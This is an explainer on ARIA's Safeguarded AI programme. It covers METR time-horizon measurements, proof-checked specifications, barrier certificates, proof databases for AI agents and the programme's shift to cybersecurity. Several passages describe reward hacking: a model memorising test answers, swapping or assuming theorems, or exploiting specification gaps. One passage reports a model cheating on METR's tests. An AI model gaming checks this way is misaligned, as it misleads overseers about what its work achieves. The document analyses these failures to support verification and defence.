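MirrorCode is therefore strong evidence that AI can write a lot of working code to an exact requirement, which is useful to ARIA. But it provides no evidence that AI can decide what the requirement should be, or prove that the code meets it in every case.

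### How reliable are the time horizons?

The exact values are much less reliable than the trend. METR's enlarged collection has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit lay. The confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", as Understanding AI reported. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

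Critics had complained that METR's chart hid the uncertainty. In the discussion of one critical post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a respondent who appears to work at METR agreed that the intervals were large and that the shortage of long tasks was a "real problem". But the respondent argued that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and METR tests every model on the same ones. If the tasks happen to be too easy, all the horizons come out too high together, so the differences between models are generally significant even where their intervals overlap.

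An independent check, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. It allowed for errors in the human times, including attempts in which people had failed. A consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring because ARIA's argument depended far more on the growth rate than on any one model's score. The check could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might distort the growth rate too.

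A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within this easier range. The gains that impressed Dalrymple in 2025 were on longer tasks, where difficulty does rise with length, so the reanalysis does little to weaken his case.

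The estimates also depend on how METR analyses and scores its tests. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published estimates, including those in the table above. Cheating became a larger problem as models grew more capable. eWeek reported in July 2026 that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model had a horizon of 11.3 hours if its cheating was counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it was counted as success.

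#### Test results and real work

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show how useful a model is in an ordinary job. METR points out that its tasks need little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks and performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

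Epoch found something similar in late 2026, when it gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the estimates, since Naam derived them from scores on Epoch's index rather than direct measurements. But a gap that large suggests that people who plan around METR's chart should expect much less help with messy work than its time horizons imply.

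METR has begun to measure some of this itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its evidence on public models in November 2026. METR had included tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

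### Which of the skills arrived by default?

Dalrymple cancelled the award because of a forecast about particular skills, so general AI progress can't show whether he was right. In the January 2025 interview, he had expected skills to improve faster where computers can check the answers. AI companies had made rapid progress in mathematics and programming for this reason, whereas feedback on philosophy or creative writing doesn't grow with computing power. He said the same limit applied to electrical and mechanical engineering for the time being, though he hoped the programme's tools would change that.

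On this reasoning, proofs and code should arrive without ARIA's help. Models of physical systems might have to wait for ARIA's tools.

#### Writing proofs

AI now has this skill, and in mathematics it went far beyond what the programme needed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). A month later OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The release included a version for the proof checker Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

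ARIA's teams can't assume they will get the same performance. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, the Navier–Stokes proof took 880,000 agent-hours, which few research groups could pay for. The gatekeeper also needs a different kind of proof. A famous conjecture is a single statement that mathematicians have refined for decades, whereas a certificate for a grid controller has to cover a huge number of possible states and a neural network with no tidy structure. Each change to the controller may also require a new certificate. Still, mathematical reasoning no longer looks like the main obstacle, as Dalrymple had forecast.

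#### Producing verified software

AI now writes both code and proofs well, so models can probably produce a good deal of verified software, which combines the two. It is less certain how large those programs can be and how much they will cost. Proving software correct has historically become disproportionately hard as programs grow, because a proof about one component relies on assumptions about the others.

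ARIA's own evidence on this is thin. In November 2025 Dalrymple relied on a decade-old precedent, in which human experts built verified software for the American defence research agency DARPA, and said only that AI "may" make such work faster and cheaper. Neither his account nor the 2026 thesis gives figures for how large a program AI can verify or what that costs. MirrorCode doesn't provide them either, because a program that matches the original in every test can still fail on an untested input.

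In May 2026 Ammann wrote that people's ability to verify software had not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. If that was right, AI companies had not yet delivered verification in a form that ordinary developers could use. That left ARIA something worth funding, but it also meant that the November 2025 forecast had only partly come true.

#### Writing correct specifications

A specification is correct if it captures what people want, and no proof checker can test that. Suppose a grid specification requires the frequency to stay within its safe range but does not require customers to be kept supplied. A controller could satisfy it by disconnecting a city whenever demand rose, and the proof would be valid despite the blackout.

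Dalrymple expected this to be much easier than building a system and proving it safe. In the January 2025 interview, he imagined large teams in which each person would approve small pieces of a specification, much as programmers at Google review one another's code. He also suggested asking a language model to look for events that a specification allows but people would find distressing. In the grid example, this search might find the disconnected city, and the engineers could then add the missing requirement.

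That method can reveal mistakes, but it can't show that none are left. METR's judgement tests are the nearest relevant evidence, because designing a good test of AI, like writing a specification, means working out what one really wants to know. The results are discouraging, but the tests measured a different task, so they don't settle the matter. Ammann's reading list includes a March 2026 paper by Shuvendu Lahiri that describes turning people's intentions into formal statements as "a grand challenge". Under the 2026 thesis, people still audit specifications. Current models can draft them, but ARIA has given no evidence that anyone could rely on those drafts unchecked.

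#### Modelling physical systems

The case for "by default" is weakest for modelling physical systems. METR's main series covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and MirrorCode covers only software. Neither measures whether an AI can write a model of a power grid that engineers would accept as the basis for a safety proof. Ammann wrote that AI's strength in coding was extending into the physical world, but gave no measurements.

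METR has looked for similar trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found exponential growth, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

A lag of that size could be decisive for a programme that ends in December 2027. Suppose that AI's horizon for physical modelling is a hundredth of its horizon for software. When the best models can do 40 hours of software work, they can do only 24 minutes of modelling. If both horizons double every four months, modelling would take about 27 months to reach 40 hours, which is early 2029 if counted from November 2026. With a tenfold lag it would take about 13 months, just as the programme was finishing. Nobody has published a figure that shows which lag is closer to the truth. In May 2026 Ammann had not decided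 whether progress would justify another call for applications in 2027.

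## What is the enlarged toolkit, and how would frontier models use it?

The toolkit is open-source software in which people and AI agents would write mathematical models and specifications, search for proofs about them, and store the proofs that a proof checker accepts. AI agents would do nearly all the searching and much of the writing, while people would mainly check whether the models and specifications are right.

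In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted tools for proving that AI could safely control cyber-physical systems. By November 2025 he was describing a toolkit to ARIA that would also cover software, hardware, systems of several AI agents, and "more informal knowledge". In 2026 Ammann made scientific modelling a separate application, and her examples included climate, ecology and the economy.

These fields need different kinds of proof. Engineers might want to prove that a processor's circuit carries out every instruction as documented, or that when a program runs on several processor cores at once, no ordering of the cores' steps can corrupt its data. Nobody can prove a climate model correct in this way, because there is no exact description of the climate to compare it with. Ammann aims instead for consistency. For example, the ocean and atmosphere parts of a model should use the same value for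 the heat that passes between them.

The division of work hardly changed. When ARIA called for developers in February 2025, it had already divided Tooling into theory, a software backend, human-computer interfaces and sociotechnical work. It also asked for version control, proof checking and informative error messages. The software's intended users changed more. In 2025 ARIA had in mind people working with AI assistants, much as programmers do in code editors such as Cursor. Ammann wants to design the backend around large numbers of agents working in parallel.

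### A common language for models

The theory teams still want a single foundation for many modelling languages. Differential equations suit a voltage that varies continuously, while a Petri net suits a process that consumes and produces discrete items. The net represents these items as tokens held in places, and each event removes tokens from some places and adds them to others. A model of a power grid may need both languages, along with probabilities and a neural network for the controller.

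Ammann wants the foundation to allow infinitely many states, and behaviour that is random, fully determined or only partly known. Her only restriction is that the set of states should be σ-compact, meaning that a countable list of compact pieces covers it, as ever larger balls cover ordinary space. She compares the most ambitious form of the project to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind databases queried with SQL.

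The mathematics comes from category theory, which studies how things relate and combine. Much of the framework comes from *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025). Each system has an interface through which other systems can affect it, such as a battery's power connection and control signal. An interaction wires several interfaces together to make a larger system, and a map relates one system to another, such as a detailed battery model to a simplified one. The theory is called "double" because it tracks interactions and maps together. Engineers can then ask whether simplifying the battery model before connecting it to the grid gives the same result as simplifying afterwards.

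The framework already covers two quite different examples, Petri nets and Moore machines. The Petri nets are joined at shared places. A Moore machine is a device whose output depends on its internal state and whose input determines the next state.

The programme's theoretical work narrowed as its intended uses expanded. According to mathematician John Baez's Azimuth post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), many teams had been designing their own formalisms, and Myers was supposed to integrate them all. Dalrymple then reduced the main project to three parts: software for programming with category theory, the framework for combining systems, and some example applications. If one framework can support all the intended uses, the programme doesn't need many formalisms, but it now depends heavily on that framework.

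#### Proving things about a world nobody can predict

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dalrymple described a world model as a basis for proving limits on the probability of events, not as a simulator that forecasts what will happen. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. The proof needs only enough information about the weather to rule out most of the ways that could happen.

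For large systems, he expects AI to use assume-guarantee reasoning, which breaks a proof into parts. One agent might prove that a battery stays within its limits as long as the grid's voltage stays in range. Another might prove that the voltage stays in range as long as the battery stays within its limits. Combined carelessly, the two proofs are circular, because each assumes what the other proves. The usual remedy is to argue forwards in time. If both conditions hold now, the two guarantees keep them true through the next moment, so neither can be the first to fail. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and Myers that applies this kind of reasoning to certificates of stability.

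Neural networks can help with these proofs even though people have to be able to read the world model's assumptions. Suppose the model contains an equation for airflow that is simple to write but very hard to solve. A neural network can propose an approximate solution, and software can substitute it into the equation and measure the mismatch. The proof then has to establish how far a solution with that mismatch could be from the true one, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the network found it.

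### A certificate worked through

A small example shows why proofs can be hard to find and easy to check. Let x be the size of a disturbance in a machine. It starts at 2, and at each step it is multiplied by 0.5 or 1.4, with equal chance. The machine is unsafe if x ever reaches 100. What is the chance that x reaches 100?

Twelve increases in a row would reach 100, since 2 × 1.4^12 is about 113, and the chance of that is 1 in 4,096. But infinitely many longer routes, with decreases mixed in, also reach 100, so adding them up one by one will not work. A simulation will not settle the question either, because even if 100 runs all stay safe, the usual statistical calculation shows only that the chance of reaching 100 is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

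The formula V = x/100 is a barrier certificate, the kind of risk score that Dalrymple proposed for the grid. It is never negative, it is at least 1 whenever the machine is unsafe, and it starts at 0.02. Its average value after one step is:

*½ × (0.5x/100) + ½ × (1.4x/100) = 0.95 × (x/100)*

So V falls by 5% on average at every step, whatever x is. If we did a huge number of runs and froze each one that became unsafe, the average of V across all the runs would never rise above its starting value of 0.02. V is at least 1 in every frozen run and never negative in any run, so at most 2% of the runs can ever be frozen. The chance of ever reaching 100 is therefore at most 0.02.

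A checker only has to read off V's value at the start and at the danger line, and confirm that 0.95 is no greater than 1. This covers every possible run, however long. It also covers every starting value below 2, because V would then start lower.

Finding a good V takes more thought. The formula V = (x/100)^1.45 is also a certificate, because its average factor per step is about 0.997. It starts at 0.0034, so it proves that the risk is at most 0.34%, a bound nearly six times tighter than the first. Checking it takes hardly any more work, but nothing in the problem points directly to the power 1.45. If the power is much higher, V rises on average and is no longer a certificate.

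For a real controller, which may depend on thousands of quantities, Ammann wants AI to train a neural network to serve as V. Checking such a certificate is harder than in the example, because the inequality has to hold at every state, not just those used in training. One method, branch and bound, divides the states into regions, calculates a limit that holds across each region, and divides a region again if the limit is too loose. If the inequality fails somewhere, the checker may find a state where it fails, and the agents can use that counterexample to improve the certificate or the controller.

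### Storing proofs for large numbers of agents

Large proofs pose organisational as well as mathematical problems. *Prove2Me* (DAPLab, 2026) reports that early attempts to have AI agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build a shared platform that divided the theorem into small tasks and recorded the dependencies. Using this platform, Anthropic's Claude finished the proof in 11 days, after proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof is 13 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean, whose main library is less than a fifth of that size (DAPLab, 2026).

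This supports Ammann's argument that software designed for human mathematicians does not suit large groups of agents. But it also shows that agents can accomplish a lot with a coordination platform built on top of Lean. A new system from ARIA has to do better than that to be justified, most plausibly by handling probabilities, physical dynamics and neural certificates alongside ordinary theorems.

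Ammann wants the new backend to store models, specifications and proofs as linked mathematical objects instead of text files. Suppose one agent is relying on the certificate V = x/100 while another studies new measurements and changes the upward jump in the world model from 1.4 to 1.6. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so if the agents edited different files, it would combine their changes without warning. But the average factor is now 1.05, so V rises on average and the certificate is no longer valid. In the database Ammann describes, the merge would fail, and the agents would see which inequality had been broken.

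Proofs would also control what agents can add. An ordinary database can require every order to belong to a customer and reject any order that does not. Ammann wants proof checking to work the same way, so that an agent can store a theorem only if it supplies a valid proof. The checker would work incrementally. After the jump changes to 1.6, it should recheck only the results that depend on that number.

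Each agent would have its own copy of the database and exchange updates with the others in the background, so none would have to wait for a central server. Proofs are well suited to this arrangement because a theorem that follows from stated assumptions remains true whatever the other agents do. Serious conflicts arise only when agents change the assumptions. The agents could follow many lines of attack in separate branches, and the database would keep both failed and successful attempts so that other agents need not repeat them.

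Some of the existing technology comes from outside formal verification. *Tenfold*, by the research lab Ink & Switch, introduces GAIOS, the lab's project for the programme. It describes how GAIOS uses Keyhive, which controls access to data that people keep on their own machines. Ammann's reading list also includes Automerge, which combines copies of a document that people have edited separately.

Faster proof checking may be harder to trust. People can trust a proof checker because its core, called the kernel, is small enough to examine thoroughly. Ammann wants checking to run in parallel, close to the AI model generating the proofs, and without a single kernel as the bottleneck. That will probably require more complicated code. One safeguard would be to let agents use the fast checker while they work, then run finished proofs through a smaller, slower one before anyone relies on them.

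#### Kolm and Lean

The programme's own proof database is called Kolm. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that developers had begun to code it but were at a very early stage. He described it as a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs and helps people write them, but above all as a decentralised database that checks proofs bit by bit as many contributors build them. He expects further gains in AI to come mainly from having many AIs work together, which he described as "a million geniuses in a data center, not one guy with a billion IQ". Kolm's main purpose is therefore to make it easy for those AIs to coordinate.

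The plan is to connect Kolm with Lean in both directions. Someone working in Lean could call Kolm as a tactic, which is a command that tries to complete part of a proof automatically. A Lean tactic normally has to produce a proof that Lean's kernel accepts, so a fault in Kolm should not turn a false statement into a Lean theorem. Kolm would also import theorems that Lean has checked, so its users could build on a great deal of existing mathematics without proving it again. Those users would be trusting Lean's kernel as well as Kolm's, and the translation between the two. If the import attaches a theorem about one definition of probability to a slightly different definition, the theorem is of no use and may do harm.

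A related project, geolog, gives a more concrete idea of how such a database might work. Lynch (2026) wrote in *An introduction to the geolog project* that several researchers in the ARIA programme were working on it, and that it had ambitious goals and some controversial theses. Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* (2026) documents a prototype with the same name, probably part of the same effort. It is less clear how geolog relates to Kolm.

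In the prototype, a user defines a theory (the kinds of things that exist and the rules they obey) and then creates examples of it. The software checks each example against the rules, works out facts that follow from them and records changes as a series of commits. In one demonstration, a Petri net has three places, A, B and C. One event moves a token from A to B, and another uses up one token from A and one from B to put a token in C. The database requires a complete record to show that two tokens in A can lead to a token in C. In that record, one token moves to B and then combines with the other to produce the token in C, with every token accounted for. An AI agent could search for such a record by any method, and the software would only have to check the one it submitted.

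According to the prototype's documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the documentation and practically the whole project. Generating code with a model is a quick way to try out ideas, but a proof checker that others will rely on needs much closer scrutiny than a prototype, whether a person or a model wrote it.

#### What AI provers can do already

People do not have to wait for Kolm to use AI in this way. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a process for verifying cryptographic code that is already in production:

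1. Translation tools convert the program from Rust, a programming language, into Lean.
2. Libraries of formal definitions supply an exact statement of what the cryptography should do.
3. Two AI provers, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, look for proofs that the translated program satisfies the statement.
4. Lean checks every proof.

Nobody has to trust the AI provers. But the proofs are about the Lean translation of the Rust program, so if the translation differs from the program in some important way, even a correct proof may not apply to the code that people run.

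### Why a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests

Suppose a company trains an AI model to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and rewards the model if the program passes ten tests. The model could write a program that recognises those ten lists and prints the right answers. The model would then get the full reward without learning to sort. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

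If the model must also prove that the program's output is in order for every possible list, the program with ten memorised answers gets no reward. It fails on other lists, so the required statement is false, and a sound checker will not accept a proof of it. Dalrymple made this argument to ARIA in November 2025. A trusted kernel gives training feedback that is much harder to exploit, because success on a few chosen cases is not enough.

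An AI could still cheat by replacing the theorem with an easier one or adding the conclusion as an assumption. Verifiers can guard against this by keeping the required statements where the AI cannot change them. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a template that puts the statements in a separate directory and uses two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check submitted Lean proofs against them. The developer's registry of such projects also lets human experts sign off on the statements. Dalrymple said that Lean proofs would have to pass SafeVerify before Kolm imported them.

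Proof checking doesn't help if the specification is wrong. The sorting specification above requires the output to be in order, but not to contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is easy. An AI trained to earn rewards with as little effort as possible may well find that program. Proof checking therefore stops an AI from cheating on particular cases, but not from exploiting anything the specification omits.

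#### When the proof is right and the answer is wrong

The disturbance example shows how much a small mistake in the specification can matter. The certificate proves that x reaches 100 with a probability of at most 2%. If the machine begins to break at 50, the danger line in the specification is too high. The same method, with V = x/50, then guarantees only that the risk of damage is at most 4%.

A mistake in the world model can be worse. Suppose the specification is right, but the real machine's upward jump is 1.6 instead of the modelled 1.4. The true chance of reaching 100 is then between about 5% and 7%, at least two and a half times the certified limit. The proof contains no error, but it applies only to the modelled machine.

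Dalrymple answered this in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution by distinguishing science from engineering. Good scientific theories tend to be short, whereas a good design, such as a modern computer chip, may have billions of components. He expected AI to produce designs and proofs too complicated for anyone to follow, but the proofs would rest on scientific assumptions that the human scientific community could just about understand and audit with AI assistance. He thought this might take many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists. He also argued that physics on the scale of human infrastructure is so well established that a scientific revolution is unlikely to upset it.

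This is more convincing for the laws of physics than for the facts about a particular installation. The equations for electric current are short and reliable, but a model of an actual grid also has to include which equipment is in which substation, what settings the engineers chose and how operators behave in an emergency. These details can't be derived from a simple theory, and somebody has to keep them up to date. The mistake in the example was a wrong number, 1.4 where the machine had 1.6, rather than a false law of nature.

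Specifications become much longer if they must also leave an untrusted AI only one acceptable answer, as ARIA had planned under the cancelled award. In Dalrymple's example of a protective face mask, engineers would add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as having the smoothest possible shape, to the requirements for cost, weight and filtration. The AI would then have to prove that exactly one design came out best. He estimated that tasks producing 5% to 12% of GDP could in principle be specified this tightly, but he did not explain how he got those figures, so they should be treated as a guess. Even a uniquely best design can be wrong if the requirements are mistaken.

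### The work left for people

As AI takes over the search for proofs, the remaining mistakes will increasingly be in specifications and assumptions. Tooling's work on human-AI interaction is meant to help people find them. Ammann wants software that helps people put their goals into words, translate between informal and formal descriptions, and see unusual cases before they approve a specification. In the sorting example, a good tool would show the user that an empty list satisfies the requirement. In the disturbance example, it might show that the guarantee fails once the upward jump exceeds 1.5, because the average factor is then above 1. An engineer who knew that the measurements were uncertain by 0.2 would see the problem immediately.

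People also need to follow the work as it happens. Ammann hopes that a small team can direct a much larger group of agents, using software that flags the important decisions and records where each one came from. After deployment, the monitor that checks incoming data against the world model should detect jumps of 1.6 quite quickly, since they are impossible under the model. It would have no data from which to detect a rare type of failure that has not yet occurred.

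ARIA originally planned, in its February 2025 call, to rely on reviews from the programme's other teams, who would rate how relevant, useful and effective the interfaces were. This was a weak test because people may like an interface that helps them approve specifications quickly, whether or not it helps them catch mistakes. A better test would be to plant known errors in specifications and measure how many reviewers find with and without the interface.

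#### Who chooses the acceptable risk?

A checker can confirm that a risk is below 2%, but it can't decide whether 2% is low enough. The machine's owner may accept that risk while the people who live next to it do not. The sociotechnical part of Tooling is for such questions. Ammann is interested in ways for the affected groups to deliberate and in mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences, even when nobody knows those preferences fully. These methods can make a compromise explicit, but people still have to decide whose preferences count and what happens if there is no agreement.

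Proofs must also be useful to organisations that did not produce them. A regulator that receives a certificate from a manufacturer needs good reason to believe the certificate applies to the product on sale rather than an earlier version or a different system, but the manufacturer may be unwilling to hand over its design. Ammann suggests adapting zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. The regulator could then check that a secret design meets a published specification, though it would still need a way to link that design to the physical product.

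### Should AI companies train their models on it?

Dalrymple hoped AI companies would use the toolkit to train their models, which would be fairly simple to arrange. A company would give its model a program and a specification, let it attempt many proofs, and reward the attempts that the checker accepted. Verified cryptography and network software could supply realistic tasks, and the improved models would make the toolkit more useful.

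The toolkit's terms would not prevent this. In 2025 ARIA required developers to release their code under two permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2, and users can choose either. ARIA had chosen openness so that rivals could check one another's AI systems. It began to emphasise training only after it cancelled the machine-learning award.

Dalrymple has since become much more critical of the general method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he urged AI companies to replace it with training in which a model judges its own work thoughtfully. He believes that if a model can pass tests by deception, rewarding it for passing them makes it more deceptive in general. A sound proof checker gives a model far fewer opportunities to deceive than ordinary tests do. But training on specifications with gaps, like the one that an empty list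 satisfies, would still reward a model for doing something other than what people wanted. Companies that train on the toolkit should therefore audit the specifications first, and look for solutions that are valid but plainly unintended.

The plan would also speed up the development of AI capabilities, which is part of its purpose. ARIA said that AI companies could use the toolkit to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". The toolkit would probably add little in mathematics, since AI companies' models are already settling famous open problems. It could do more to improve reasoning about software, hardware and physical systems, where good formal problems are scarcer.

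Better reasoning about software can help attackers as well as defenders. An agent that tries and fails to prove a program secure may discover how to break into it. Defenders have an advantage because a proof rules out every attack of the kind it covers, while a flaw helps an attacker only until somebody fixes it. The advantage matters only if defenders verify and update their systems before attackers examine them, and many organisations are slow to install even ordinary security fixes. On balance, releasing the toolkit seems reasonable, because companies would keep improving this reasoning without it, and defenders would have fewer tools for using it. The case would be weaker if ARIA released only training problems, and much stronger if important software came with proofs.

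## Why did applications move from power grids and clinical trials to cybersecurity?

ARIA moved Applications to cybersecurity in early 2026 because it had concluded that people could already get hold of dangerous AI. Defending society against that AI now seemed more urgent than showing companies a safer way to deploy it. Dalrymple also thought the programme needed results sooner and expected software to provide them faster than physical systems would.

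### The original plan

When ARIA sought applications teams in August 2024, Dalrymple set the ambitious goal of having an operator in a safety-critical field use a Safeguarded AI product in its everyday work by 2028. Phase 1 offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot projects lasting until March 2026. Both product developers and potential customers could apply. In Phase 2, two to four full-time teams would share a little over £8 million to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. ARIA planned to decide on Phase 2 in early 2026.

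ARIA (2024) gave balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as typical uses. One Phase 1 project, Oxford's SAGEflex, worked on the grid. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, and small changes in how people use them could free up as much energy as several big power stations. The SAGEflex team studied multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to make local decisions while working together. According to the University of Oxford (2025), grid operators had not adopted this technique because it lacked safety guarantees. The project aimed to prepare test problems and software for the gatekeeper rather than run part of the grid, and was due to end in May 2026 (University of Oxford, *SAGEflex*). PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a new method for coordinating large numbers of devices among the results.

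ARIA excluded verified software from the 2024 call, although Dalrymple considered it highly suitable for a simpler gatekeeper. A grid controller needs a separate world model of power lines and customers. For a program, the rules of the programming language already determine what each instruction does, so a specification can build on them directly. Dalrymple argued against including verified software because AI researchers already believed it was possible and valuable, whereas ARIA's mission was to change people's minds about what was possible. He invited specialists in verified software to suggest physical problems instead, and said that a separate call would be open to software proposals.

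### SAILS and the drug supply chain

One Phase 1 project, SAILS, studied supply chains for medicines. The start-up HASH led it with computer scientists from Oxford (HASH, *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, 2025). During 2025 the team held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 people at more than 40 companies. It turned the processes the interviewees described into mathematical models and identified six promising uses, which HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* sets out.

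One of these uses is keeping vaccines cold. Suppose a shipment that has to stay between 2°C and 8°C is running late and slowly warming up. The world model would include the batch's temperature history, the weather forecast, the likely journey time on each route and the stock available elsewhere. The AI controller could let the shipment continue, pause it in a cold store, change its route or send a replacement. It would try to keep waste, delay and cost low, but the specification would forbid some actions outright:

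- delivering a batch that has failed a quality assessment or still needs one;
- intervening in a way that makes overheating more likely;
- taking stock from a higher-priority destination for a lower-priority one.

HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, explained the mathematics in a post for Ink & Switch. The model is an extended Petri net in which each token represents an item such as a batch of vaccine. Each token carries its own temperature and remaining shelf life, which change continuously and partly at random. If the model allows for a port closure, an equipment failure and a surge in demand at the same time, a certificate would cover that combination even if no past shipment had experienced it.

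These rules have a gap like the one in the grid specification, which a controller could satisfy by disconnecting a city. If the cooling fails far from any cold store, the controller can satisfy all three rules by not delivering the vaccine, so the specification must also limit the risk of shortages.

The team found that much of the information it needed was missing. Company data was often incomplete, suppliers were sometimes unwilling to share theirs, and experienced staff kept many of the real rules in their heads. Vilkinsons said in ARIA's *HASH* (2026) that a process that looks like 10 steps may have 50, with 20 branches. Many interviewees also wanted to approve an AI system's decisions before they took effect. HASH therefore expected companies to start by combining their data, then add monitoring, prediction and recommendations, and only then automate decisions. It planned its first pilots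 for 2026.

### ARIA's reason for cancelling Phase 2

ARIA cancelled Phase 2 in a notice on its programme page. The notice has no exact date, but it refers to the November 2025 announcement as "late last year", so it must date from 2026. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award in November and reviewed Applications only afterwards, though some accounts treat the two decisions as one. ARIA let all the Phase 1 projects finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

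ARIA explained that AI had advanced faster than it had projected. This had disproved a hypothesis behind the original plan, that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI "openly available". Dual-use AI can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes.

ARIA had wanted Applications to demonstrate an alternative to selling access to a general-purpose chatbot. A company with a dangerous model would keep it private and sell only narrow products made with it, such as a certified grid controller. A successful demonstration might persuade companies to work this way, but it would come too late for any dangerous model they had already released. The certified controller would still make the grid safer to run, but it would not stop a criminal from using the released model to attack the grid.

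ARIA did not say which models had falsified the hypothesis, or whether "openly available" meant open-weight or on sale. Later evidence about cyberattacks supports ARIA's claim on either meaning. ARIA noted in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, its developer, rated as high-severity. The same skill helps both defenders, who fix vulnerabilities, and attackers, who exploit them. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

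The hypothesis is false if it means that the public would have no access to dangerous AI, but developers can still restrict their most capable models for a time. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on an index of AI capability while only selected users had access to it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026). Delaying wider access is useful mainly because it lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, which is a good argument for funding defence quickly.

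It is a weaker argument for dropping the whole second phase of physical projects. Those projects were also supposed to show that AI with safety guarantees is worth paying for, which doesn't depend on who can obtain dangerous models. ARIA could have funded one or two physical teams alongside the cybersecurity work.

### Faster results and a verified firewall

Before ARIA cancelled Phase 2, Dalrymple had already given it two practical reasons to favour software: the need for earlier results and the much faster feedback loops in information technology. SAILS needed a year of interviews and modelling before it could start its pilots, whereas a team that verifies network software can invite attackers to test it within weeks, without waiting for a factory or a medicines regulator.

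His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between two fixed points. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for these connections but now use the internet, which gives distant attackers a way in. Dalrymple did not describe a design. A simple version might put a small device at each end of the connection, with a specification like this:

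*The device passes on a message only if the authorised device at the other end sent it, nobody has altered it, and it has a permitted form.*

The proof would cover every sequence of messages that an attacker could send, including malformed ones meant to crash the device. The equipment behind the firewall could be old and full of flaws, as long as attackers had no other route to it. But the proof would not protect against an attacker who took over the control room at the other end and sent harmful commands in a permitted form, or against someone cutting the cable.

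### What HACMS proved, and at what cost

Dalrymple's evidence that such software could withstand attack came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme from the 2010s. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was ARIA's incoming chief executive when Dalrymple proposed the firewall and has since taken up the post.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that DARPA first gave professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles, along with their documentation and source code. The attackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

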